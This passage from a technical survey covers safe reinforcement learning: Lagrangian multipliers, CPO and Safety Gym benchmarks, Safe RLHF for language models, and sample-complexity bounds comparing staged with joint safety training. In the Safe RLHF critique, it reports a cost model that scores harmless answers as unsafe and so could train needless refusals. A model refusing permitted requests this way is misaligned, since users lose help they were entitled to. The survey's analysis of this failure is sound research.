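The robot reaches the limit with a multiplier of 0 because it has not yet exceeded the limit, so it speeds up again and overshoots. The multiplier then rises to 2, which exactly cancels the effect of the reward, so the robot stays at 6 bumps, still too fast. By the time it is back at 4 bumps, the multiplier has risen to 4, so it keeps slowing down. Iteration 7 matches iteration 1, and the cycle repeats.

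*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the problem using control engineering. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control, and poorly tuned integral controllers swing back and forth like this. The warehouse robot never settles because its reward rises at a constant rate. Diminishing returns would damp the swings, though sometimes slowly. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that settled slowly, in most of the simulated environments they tried.

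Their remedy adds two terms to the multiplier. A proportional term responds to the current violation, and a derivative term responds to a rising cost, even before it reaches the limit. In the warehouse example, suppose the multiplier is the running total plus the current excess. At iteration 2 the robot is 2 bumps over, so the multiplier jumps to 4 instead of 2. The speed drops to 4, the excess disappears, the multiplier falls back to 2, and the robot stays at 4 bumps from then on.

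A larger integral step also suppressed the oscillations in the experiments, but it reduced reward, apparently because the multiplier kept jumping between extremes. With the proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the reward stayed high.

### Safe on average, at the end, or throughout

The warehouse robot averages exactly 4 bumps per trip over each six-iteration cycle, so its training average is within the limit. Whether the finished robot is safe depends on when training stops, since it makes 6 bumps per trip after iteration 3 but 2 after iteration 5. It wasn't always safe during training, because it broke the limit in two of every six iterations.

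People often confuse these guarantees. Convergence proofs for the Lagrangian method typically concern the policy that training converges to. Stooke and colleagues point out that these proofs rely on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, which allows many violations before the penalty takes full effect. An average over training can also hide large swings that cancel out.

The rover's certificate covered each move, but the limits here usually apply to the expected total for a trip. A policy could therefore meet its limit at every update and still take dangerous actions. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which can collide with another vehicle in a single moment.

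### CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and Safety Gym

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces CPO, a method meant to keep the policy close to the limit throughout training. At each update, CPO considers only policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most $\delta$. Among those whose predicted cost is within the limit, it chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. This amounts to computing a new multiplier at each update instead of carrying one over from the last. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost.

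The predictions can be wrong, so the guarantee allows some excess:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, when the new policy chooses one action instead of the old policy. The bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_C=0.1$, it allows an excess of 140. If an unsafe step has a cost of 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the theorem doesn't rule out any policy at these settings.

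CPO did better in practice than this suggests. Achiam and colleagues rewarded simulated robots for running in a circle wider than the safe area, or for collecting apples among bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while a primal-dual method with equivalent policy updates often exceeded the limit or overcorrected. A four-legged robot trained with the primal-dual method stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost spiked. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot safe but substantially reduced its reward.

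PPO-Lagrangian is the simpler baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. It uses advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the policy's usual behavior in that state. The Lagrangian version replaces the reward advantage $A_R$ with $A_R-\lambda A_C$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier and $A_C$ is the cost advantage, and needs few other changes to the code. TRPO-Lagrangian makes the same replacement in an older algorithm, trust region policy optimization.

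In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared these methods in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments they had built for the purpose. The 18 environments combined three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo"), three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two levels of danger. Hazards and goals moved to random positions at the start of each episode, so a robot couldn't memorize a route. An episode lasted 1,000 steps. Each unsafe step added 1 to the episode's cost, and the cost limit was 25. The researchers trained every method with three random seeds, for 10 million steps with the point and car and 100 million with Doggo.

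| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

All figures are relative to PPO with no limit. CPO kept most of the reward but went well over the limit, while the Lagrangian methods nearly met it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement noted that this overturned an earlier result that Achiam had helped produce. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors, and inferred that these environments were harder than those CPO had been tested on before.

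The ranking is tentative because the researchers used only three seeds, tuned the settings by hand, and left out a learned danger predictor that had helped CPO in the 2017 paper. PPO with no limit earns some of its score by driving through hazards, and nobody knows the best score a safe robot could reach, so a reward of 0.24 does not mean that the method lost 76% of the achievable reward.

### Penalties that start before the limit

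A multiplier that starts at zero has no effect until the policy breaks the limit. Several newer methods act sooner. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, add a barrier, a penalty that grows as the policy approaches the limit from the safe side. If $g$ is the predicted cost minus the limit, the penalty inside the limit is

$$-\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log(-g),$$

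with a straight line taking over very close to the limit and beyond it. The effective price of one more unit of cost is then $1/(\tau\cdot\text{slack})$. With $\tau=10$, the price is 0.1 when the slack is 1, rises to 1 when the slack is 0.1, and stays at 10 once the slack falls to 0.01. The method also gives a bonus for exploring near the boundary in ways that reduce cost.

Yang and colleagues trained four simulated walking robots with speed-related cost limits, using six seeds. The table shows average results with 95% confidence intervals.

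| Robot (cost limit) | TRPO-Lagrangian: reward | Cost | Early penalty: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,307 ± 164 | 260 ± 40 | 1,342 ± 59 | 240 ± 3 |
| Walker2d (333) | 2,786 ± 543 | 296 ± 61 | 3,573 ± 272 | 313 ± 18 |
| Ant (465) | 3,444 ± 375 | 467 ± 110 | 3,752 ± 228 | 448 ± 9 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,303 ± 1,634 | 515 ± 294 | 3,747 ± 167 | 432 ± 16 |

The early-penalty method's steadier costs are more convincing than its higher rewards. Its average cost stayed below the limit for all four robots, with far narrower intervals. Its average rewards were also higher, but the reward intervals overlap in every case. The comparison leaves out the controller-style multiplier from 2020, so we can't tell whether an early penalty works better than a more responsive multiplier.

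*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) did include that multiplier among its baselines. The paper's method, IP3O, gives a small bonus for staying inside the limit and a growing penalty for exceeding it. The bonus levels off with distance from the limit, so a robot can't do well just by staying as far from danger as possible. IP3O had the fewest violations in two of three groups of environments and came close to the best method in the third.

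The setting $\alpha$ controls the size of the bonus. Hazra and colleagues used 0.5, 0.1 and 1.0 in the three groups. In a separate test on two robots, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 increased reward but led to frequent violations. The multiplier was supposed to find this trade-off automatically, but it now depends partly on tuning $\alpha$.

They also state a theorem that a fixed penalty factor gives the same solution as the original problem if it is at least as large as the ideal multiplier. The warehouse robot, whose ideal multiplier is 2, is a counterexample. With a factor of 3 and $\alpha=1$, the bonus for slack near the limit outweighs the reward for speed, and the best speed drops from 4 to about 3.6. The two solutions match when the factor equals the ideal multiplier, which nobody knows in advance. Stable training may justify a slightly cautious robot, but the caution reduces its reward.

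Other researchers have kept the multiplier and improved its controller. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and treats the classic and 2020 multipliers as special cases of its own. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state. On its own, the network makes the oscillation worse and can penalize safe states for being near dangerous ones, so the method adds a penalty term that responds to violations immediately.

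### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied this approach to language models. Its first step is to collect separate human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks for advice on becoming a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal, but the refusal is more harmless. Annotators who must pick one better response have to weigh the two qualities, and may weigh them differently. In Safe RLHF, annotators first label each response safe or unsafe, where "safe" means no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

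The helpfulness rankings train a reward model in the usual way. The harmlessness data train a cost model $C(x,y)$, whose scores should be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful response, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big),$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for a response labeled unsafe and $-1$ for one labeled safe, and the prompt $x$ is left out for brevity. The ranking term puts responses in order of harm, and the label terms fix the zero point. Without a zero point, the cost model could say which of two answers was worse but not whether either one was acceptable.

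Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues replaced this with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every possible response:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\le 0.$$

Here $d$ is a margin that the developer can raise to make harmful responses rarer. Training then follows the primal-dual loop. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) identifies the algorithm as PPO-Lagrangian. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to prompts with images, tracks cost with a moving average so that a single unusual batch of responses can't move the multiplier far.

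Dai and colleagues ran the process three times on Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave both harmless and harmful answers. In each round they collected new judgments, refitted both scoring models and trained again. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. Human evaluators found the final model more helpful and more harmless, and Dai and colleagues report that their method balanced the two goals better than a fixed weighting of the two scores. *BeaverTails* (2023) also reports lower costs on adversarial prompts after Safe RLHF, but a cost model assigned those scores, so the result depends on that model's accuracy. Neither experiment compared joint with staged training, although Wachi, Tran and colleagues later tested their stepwise method against Safe RLHF.

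### Criticisms and replies

Safe RLHF limits the average cost, so harmless responses, which have negative costs, can offset harmful ones. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +9, the average is zero and the constraint holds. A larger margin $d$ makes such offsetting harder but doesn't rule it out.

Several methods replace the constraint on average cost. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires the safety constraint to hold with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO keeps Safe RLHF's constrained objective but uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning, which removes one source of instability.

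Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to both the multiplier and the cost model. Their replacement for the multiplier is a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\max\big(J_C(\pi),\,0\big).$$

It matters that the penalty applies only to bumps beyond the limit. If every bump lost the warehouse robot 3 points, it would stop, because each unit of speed would earn 2 points and lose 3. If every bump lost it 1 point, it would keep accelerating. Achiam and colleagues saw much the same thing with their four-legged robot in 2017. With a fixed penalty of 1, it had very high safety costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Deducting 3 points only for each bump beyond the fourth would keep the warehouse robot near the limit, and so would deducting 30.

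A fixed penalty can still be too small to enforce the limit. Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under their objective exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if the penalty $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With rewards between 0 and 10 and an allowed excess of 0.1, this guarantee requires a penalty of at least 100. In practice they use a moderate fixed value chosen without reference to $R_{\max}$, so the theorem doesn't cover their trained models. Fixing the penalty addresses the complaint about instability, but they acknowledge that their constraint, like Safe RLHF's, still holds only in expectation.

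Pandit and colleagues object that Safe RLHF's cost model gives high scores to some safe answers, which could teach a model to refuse needlessly. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock, and the response suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model gave this response 0.80, where scores above zero count as unsafe. It even gave 0.70 to a refusal that called a request "dangerous and unethical". They conclude that the cost model reacts to keywords rather than meaning.

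They also offer a less persuasive mathematical explanation. They argue that, because five responses to one prompt make ten pairs but have only five safety labels, the ranking terms could outweigh the labels and push a safe response's score above zero. But in Dai and colleagues' loss, every pair includes the labels of both responses, so ten pairs contribute twenty label terms. The problem arises only if training counts each label once. The keyword examples don't depend on this argument and are better evidence.

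Pandit and colleagues train a cost model using only safe and unsafe labels. It agrees with human judgments about 92% of the time, and human evaluators preferred the finished system in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Since the system changes both the cost model and the penalty, the 60% figure alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. Under the new labels, any information that could be used for harm also counts as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, so a useful answer to the novelist might be labeled unsafe even though the locksmith answer passes.

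Dai and colleagues respond to the worry about refusals by pointing out that the multiplier falls once the average cost is low enough, so training doesn't keep pushing the model to be more cautious. This works only if the cost model is accurate. If it scores harmless answers as harmful, the multiplier will stay high and training will continue to favor refusals.

### The case for training on both at once

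One premise of the argument for joint training is that the constraint applies at every update. Under joint training, a rise in unsafe answers like the one in Olmo 3 would increase the measured cost, which would increase the multiplier.

Joint training can apply a safety constraint without satisfying it. The multiplier rises only after the cost has risen, and only in response to harms that the cost model detects. Reward optimization may produce harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe, which is a reason to refit the cost model between rounds, as Dai and colleagues did. The constraint also applies only during the joint stage. If a developer runs Safe RLHF and then trains the model on math problems with no cost term, the model merely inherits its safety from the joint stage, as it would from a separate safety stage.

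The other premise is that joint training sets the trade-off where reward and safety conflict. A developer who trains for safety first has to decide how cautious the system should be before seeing how much reward that caution gives up. With a multiplier, the developer chooses only the safety limit, and training adjusts the penalty to meet it. Ray and colleagues argue that this suits safety requirements, because people can state an acceptable accident rate more easily than they can guess the penalty that produces it.

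But a single multiplier gives safety the same weight in every conflict with reward. A language model may need a high weight for questions about weapons and a low one for questions about locks, and a multiplier based on the average can't provide both. The right multiplier also depends on the scale of the rewards. If they are ten times larger, it must be ten times larger too, and the usual step size takes much longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues largely solved this scaling problem by rescaling the reward and constraint updates to the same size, which weakens one of StageOpt's arguments for handling reward and safety separately.

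For some harms, it may be wrong to set any rate at which reward can offset them. Instead of setting such a rate, Lin and colleagues train two controllers. An emergency controller learns to keep the system out of unsafe states even when the regular controller makes the worst possible choice, and the regular controller learns to perform well given that protection. Both learn at the same time, but the emergency controller learns faster, so the method comes close to teaching safety first without a separate training stage.

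The Doggo results raise a more basic doubt about whether a system can learn a difficult skill and a safety limit together. With no limit, PPO learned to walk and reach goals. With the limit, PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.00 of that reward and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.05 after 100 million steps. Both did much better with the point and car, which don't have to learn to walk, so the problem is probably learning to walk and to stay within the limit at the same time. Ray and colleagues didn't test whether Doggo would do better if it learned to walk before learning to avoid hazards.

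## How many samples each order needs

Doggo trained for 100 million steps, and it's hard to say how many it would have needed if it had learned in stages. Theorists can answer such questions for simpler problems, where a learner can list every state in a table. For one task with one safety limit, their results mostly favor learning reward and safety together. Learning in stages looks better when the learner can reuse the same exploration for many later tasks.

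### Reading a sample bound

Sample complexity is the number of trials an algorithm needs to return, with high probability, a policy whose expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best. A trial is usually an episode, meaning one run of $H$ steps from a starting state. Sample complexity also depends on the number of states ($S$) and available actions ($A$).

Take a bound of $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes. Suppose a delivery robot moves among 100 locations, has 4 actions, and takes 10 steps per trip. Each step earns at most 1 point, so a trip earns at most 10, and a policy within 1 point of the best is good enough. The bound is then

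$$\frac{10^5\times 100^2\times 4}{1^2}=4\text{ billion episodes}.$$

That number is a poor basis for planning a project, because bounds like this leave out constants and logarithms and cover the worst possible environment. They are more useful for showing how the number of episodes grows. Doubling the number of locations or halving the permitted error requires four times as many episodes, and doubling the length of each trip requires 32 times as many.

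An upper bound means that some algorithm never needs more than the stated number of samples, up to omitted factors, while a lower bound means that every algorithm needs at least that many in some cases. If only an upper bound is known, a better algorithm might need fewer samples.

### Exploring before anyone names a reward

The formula in the example comes from *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020). In their setting, the learner first explores without seeing any reward. It must then stop exploring and receives a reward function, which may be chosen to be as difficult as possible. Using only the data it has already collected, the learner must produce a near-optimal policy for that reward and for any others that follow.

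Their algorithm invents its own rewards to make sure it goes everywhere:

1. For each location and each step of the trip, pretend that being there at that step earns 1 point and everything else earns nothing. Run an ordinary reward-seeking algorithm on this made-up task and keep the policies it tries.
2. Repeatedly pick one of the saved policies at random, run it for an episode, and record where each action led.
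3. From these records, estimate the probability of every possible move.
4. When a real reward arrives, plan with the estimated probabilities.

If no policy can reach a location more than once in a million trips, ignoring it loses almost no reward, whatever is there. The algorithm therefore needs good data only on locations that some policy can reach reasonably often.

This flexibility requires more episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that any algorithm with their guarantee needs at least about $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case, compared with about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ for a single reward known from the start. That is $S$ times as many, or 100 times as many for the delivery robot.

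A junction with 100 exits shows where the factor comes from. Each of the robot's four actions sends it to a random exit, and the odds differ slightly between actions. If the value of each exit is known, the robot needs to estimate only the average value of each action, which takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ tries per action. But if someone may later put rewards behind any combination of exits, it needs the odds for all 100, and learning them that accurately takes about $S/\epsilon^2$ tries. The proof uses an environment where the number of such junctions is proportional to $S$, and a later reward can make the robot's performance depend on any of them.

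The lower bound assumes an unlimited number of possible rewards. The extra factor isn't necessary when the reward is fixed in advance but hidden during exploration, a question Jin and colleagues had left open. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) explains that a later algorithm, VI-Zero, handles $N$ fixed rewards with a number of samples that grows with $SA\log N$. Exploring first therefore takes far fewer samples for a system that will have a few dozen tasks than for one that must be ready for any reward.

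The upper bound also has a second term, $S^4AH^7/\epsilon$, which is a million times larger than the first in the delivery example. The first term is larger only when $\epsilon$ is below about one millionth. As is usual, the comparisons below use only the term that dominates at very high accuracy, so they are a rough guide for anyone who needs a decent policy soon.

### Why the gap disappears in linear problems

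A table has no way to use what the robot learns in one location to predict what will happen in another. A linear Markov decision process does. It describes each state and action by a list of $d$ known features, $\phi(s,a)$, and assumes that

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\langle \phi(s,a),\,\mu(s')\rangle,$$

where the learner has to find the weights $\mu(s')$. Rewards are linear in the same features. The number of states can be infinite, because the difficulty depends on $d$ instead.

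*Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives a reward-free algorithm for this setting that needs about $d^2H^5/\epsilon^2$ episodes. It also proves that learning for a single known reward can take at least $d^2H^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. The two bounds match except for powers of $H$, so knowing the reward in advance doesn't improve the dependence on $d$ or $\epsilon$ in the worst case.

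Their proof starts from a problem in which each action is a direction in $d$-dimensional space, and the best direction depends on $d$ unknown signs. The learner has to work out most of the signs to find a good action, so even though it knows exactly what it is looking for, it has no irrelevant part of the problem to skip.

So the gap closes because a single known reward can be harder to optimize here than in a table, not because exploring for every reward takes especially few samples. A table is a linear problem with $d=SA$, so the bound would grow with $S^2A^2$ there, which is worse than the $S^2A$ of the table methods. The result also leaves a factor of $H^3$ between the two bounds, or 1,000 for ten-step trips. Wagenmaker and colleagues think better proofs would remove it.

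### From free exploration to a safety limit

Miryoosefi and Jin showed that reward-free exploration is almost enough to solve a constrained problem. Once the robot knows where its actions lead, it needs very little further experience to plan how to balance reward and safety.

The first step is to treat the reward as another limit by asking whether any policy can earn a reward of at least $R$ while staying within the safety limit. A binary search then finds the highest $R$ that works, which adds only a logarithmic factor.

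For each $R$, the method looks for a policy whose average totals satisfy all the limits:

1. Explore without a reward, as before.
2. Put a weight on each limit and combine them into one score.
3. Plan the best policy for that score, using the exploration data.
4. Run the policy for one episode and record its total reward and cost.
5. Shift weight toward whichever limits the totals missed.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about $H^2/\epsilon^2$ times, then return a policy that picks one of the planned policies at random for each episode.

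The weights do the same job as Lagrange multipliers. In ordinary joint training, each change in the multiplier requires fresh experience with the new policy, whereas here each change in the weights requires one episode. For the delivery robot, that adds on the order of 100 episodes for each $R$, far fewer than exploration requires.

The whole procedure needs about $\min\{m,S\}\,H^4SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes for $m$ constraints. The best direct method that Miryoosefi and Jin cite needs $H$ times fewer. With one or two constraints there's no extra factor of $S$, because the later scores are all combinations of the same few quantities. Miryoosefi and Jin also apply the method to linear problems, where it needs about $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$ episodes.

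This method collects data first, then optimizes safety and reward together. During the first stage, the robot learns how the world works without favoring safe or useful behavior. A physical robot needs more protection than the theorem provides, because the theorem limits neither crashes nor lost reward during exploration, and it allows the final policy to miss its limits by up to $\epsilon$.

### Exploring without breaking the limit

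*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) presents SWEET, a method that, with high probability, keeps the expected cost of every exploration episode within a limit. After exploring, SWEET can plan for any reward, with a different safety limit if necessary.

The most important assumption is that someone supplies a safe baseline policy whose expected cost is known to be below the limit by at least some margin $\kappa$. Huang and colleagues suggest using a system that already works, such as a rule-based driving program. The baseline has the same role as SafeOpt's seed, but it is a complete way of behaving instead of a single safe decision.

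SWEET is also given the cost of each action in each state, so it only has to learn where actions lead. It assumes that the safest possible policy has a cost below the limit by some positive amount $\Delta$, both for the limit during exploration and for any limit that applies later.

At first, the robot runs only the baseline. Once it can predict the baseline's cost accurately enough, it chooses among the policies whose predicted cost, plus an allowance for error, stays within the limit. It runs the one with the least certain predictions, updates its estimates, and repeats until the uncertainty is small.

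This can prepare the robot for a later task with a looser limit, even if the best policy for that task would exceed the exploration limit, because the limit applies to an average. Suppose the expected cost may be at most 0.10 per trip, the baseline's cost is 0.05, and a reckless policy's cost is 1. A robot that follows the reckless policy on one trip in 20 and the baseline on the rest has an expected cost of 0.0975, which is within the limit. It can therefore learn about reckless behavior by occasionally engaging in it. The proof uses mixtures like this to show that enough certainty about safe policies also limits the uncertainty about unsafe ones.

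Wachi and Sui's rover couldn't do this because its limit applied at every step, so "safe exploration" in the title means something much weaker than it did for the rover.

The claim of "nearly no additional" samples also depends on the margins. Huang and colleagues scale rewards and costs so that each totals at most 1 per episode. If the later task has no safety limit, SWEET needs about

$$\frac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\Big(\frac1{\epsilon^2}+\frac1{\kappa^2}\Big)$$

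episodes, where the best unrestricted methods need $HS^2A/\epsilon^2$. Safety adds no further powers of $S$, $A$ or $H$, which is a real achievement. But if $\Delta$ is 0.1, the bound is 100 times larger. If the later task has a limit with the same slack, the bound gains another factor of $1/\Delta^2$ and becomes 10,000 times larger. A weak baseline matters less, because the term with $\kappa$ doesn't grow as the required accuracy increases. These are upper bounds, so the real price of safe exploration might be lower, but the theorem doesn't show that it is negligible when the limit is tight.

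Without a safe baseline, the learner has accidents while it learns. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) count every step on which the learner exceeds its limit and don't let safe steps cancel out unsafe ones. Their algorithm first treats every state as safe. As it learns, it marks unsafe states, then works backward to find states from which every action might lead to an unsafe state.

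Their reward-free version needs only slightly more samples than earlier methods that ignored safety, and the difference disappears as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Its total violation grows at most with the square root of the number of training steps, so four times as much training might double the total while the average per step falls. Xiong and colleagues prove that when the learner can see rewards, no algorithm can, in the worst case, keep violations growing more slowly than this and still earn a reasonable amount of reward.

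### Learning one task under one limit

The alternative is to learn the constrained task directly. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) shows how many samples this takes with a simulator that can give the result of any action in any state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) obtains matching results for a learner that has to travel to each state itself. In both papers, a primal-dual algorithm updates a policy and a multiplier using an estimated model of the environment.

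The answer depends on how strictly the final policy must obey the limit:

| Requirement for the final policy | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Expected cost at most $\epsilon$ over the limit | $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ |
| Expected cost within the limit | $SAH^5/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |

The first is also the cost of learning with no safety limit at all. (It has one more $H$ than the earlier figure for a known reward because the effects of actions can change from step to step.) In the second, $\zeta$ is the slack of the safest policy,

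$$\zeta=b-\min_\pi J_C(\pi),$$

where $b$ is the limit and $J_C(\pi)$ is the policy's expected cost. Theorists call this the Slater constant. If the delivery robot may have 4 bumps per trip and its safest policy averages 3, then $\zeta$ is 1.

Going from a small violation to none is expensive because the learner never knows a policy's cost exactly. To be sure of staying within the limit, it must aim below it by a margin at least as large as its measurement error. Suppose that margin is $\Delta_b$. One way to lower the average cost by $\Delta_b$ is to use the safest policy on a fraction $\Delta_b/\zeta$ of trips. Each of those trips might lose up to $H$ points of reward, so the average loss is at most

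$$H\,\frac{\Delta_b}{\zeta}.$$

To keep this below $\epsilon$, the margin can be no larger than $\epsilon\zeta/H$, and the learner must measure costs to within that margin. If violations of up to $\epsilon$ were acceptable, measuring costs to within about $\epsilon$ would be enough. The strict version therefore needs measurements $H/\zeta$ times more precise, which takes $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as many samples because error shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of samples.

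For the delivery robot, the bound is 400,000 episodes for the relaxed version. For the strict version, it is 40 million if the slack is 1 and 4 billion if the slack is 0.1. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth in general. In their hardest cases, a tiny error in measuring the cost makes the best policy look unsafe, and the next best option earns much less.

If the safest policy only just meets the limit, $\zeta$ is zero and the strict bound becomes infinite. This always happens when the limit is zero accidents, because no policy can have fewer, so these theorems don't apply to the strictest kind of safety. The rover avoided this problem because it could measure how steep a slope was without waiting for an accident.

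Multiple limits can also reduce the slack. A robot might be able to save a lot of energy or avoid many bumps, but have little room to do both. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) measures the slack by finding the policy whose smallest margin is largest. Slack matters for tasks with no natural end, too. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), the strict bound again grows with $1/\zeta^2$.

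The algorithms require the slack $\zeta$ as an input, but estimating it takes relatively few samples. Vaswani and colleagues can estimate it to within a factor of two using $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ simulator samples, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. With ten such steps and $\epsilon=1$, this is about 1% of the samples needed to solve the strict problem. A short stage devoted only to safety can therefore be worthwhile even when the main training learns safety and reward together.

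In Liu and colleagues' strict theorem, "zero violation" refers only to the final policy, so some training episodes may be unsafe. The final policy is a random mixture of all the policies the learner tried, and only the mixture's average cost has to meet the limit.

### When staging pays off

The table below puts these results on a common scale, where 1 is the number of samples needed to learn one known reward with no safety limit. In SWEET's units, a slack of $\zeta$ becomes $\zeta/H$. The last two columns are for the delivery robot.

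| What the robot does | Relative cost | Slack of 5 | Slack of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns one task directly, with small violations | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Learns one task directly, with none in the final policy | $H^2/\zeta^2$ | 4 | 100 |
| Explores freely, then plans one task with small violations | $H$ | 10 | 10 |
| Explores freely, then plans for any reward | $S$ | 100 | 100 |
| Explores safely, then plans for any reward with no limit | $SH^2/\zeta^2$ | 400 | 10,000 |
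| Explores safely, then plans for any reward within a limit of equal slack | $SH^4/\zeta^4$ | 1,600 | 1,000,000 |

Every row comes from a theorem, but comparisons between rows involve some inference. Matching lower bounds exist for direct learning and for free exploration with any reward. The other three rows are upper bounds that better algorithms could reduce. The guarantees also differ, since only safe exploration keeps the robot within its limit while it learns.

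For one task in a simulator, the case for joint learning is strong, because exploring first has a higher sample bound and is no safer. With many tasks, exploring first can need fewer samples. Learning $N$ tasks separately takes about $N$ times as many samples as learning one, while a single round of free exploration takes $S$ times as many and works for all of them. By this estimate, the delivery robot would need about 100 tasks before exploring first used fewer samples. That number could be considerably lower if the tasks were listed in advance, since the samples needed to explore first would then grow only with the logarithm of $N$. But a joint learner could reuse data from earlier tasks, which would raise the number.

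A second argument for staging is that safety may be easy to measure on its own. None of these bounds reflect this advantage, because they weight every episode equally. StageOpt suits a rover that can check slopes from a distance but has to drill to learn a cell's scientific value, because thousands of safety readings might take less effort than a few reward readings.

Joint learning has the advantage when only a small part of the environment matters for the task. A robot that delivers parcels along one corridor doesn't need to know the rest of the building. This is also an inference, because the worst-case bounds for a known reward still count every state. The better evidence comes from an experiment on the Mars terrain, where Wachi and Sui's rover did much better when it stopped surveying ground that couldn't improve its reward.

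The theorems are much less informative about language models. In the usual setup, a model's response is its only action, so it has no map to explore and no later state to predict. Most of the samples in these bounds go toward learning where actions lead, whereas a language model's developers use samples to learn which responses people consider helpful or harmful. They can't use a factor of $S$ or $H$ from a delivery robot to decide whether to teach helpfulness or harmlessness first.

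## How much reward the safety stage costs

StageOpt's reward guarantee covers only its certified region. If that region leaves out most of the good decisions, the guarantee is of little use, even if the method needs few samples. In language models, safety training may also reduce reward by damaging the skills that earn it.

### Where the reward goes

Suppose a machine has a dial, and the reward equals the dial's setting. Settings from 0 to 4 and from 7 to 9 are safe, and all others are unsafe. The safety stage starts from a seed setting of 1 and certifies settings up to 3.8. A staged method that settles on 3.8 gets 5.2 less reward than the best safe setting, which is 9.

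Uncertainty accounts for 0.2 of this. Near the edge of the safe region, the lower confidence bound drops below the threshold before the true safety value does, so the method can't certify the stretch from 3.8 to 4. More readings would shrink this margin. An interleaved method might leave a smaller margin, because it would take more of its readings at the upper edge, where the reward is highest.

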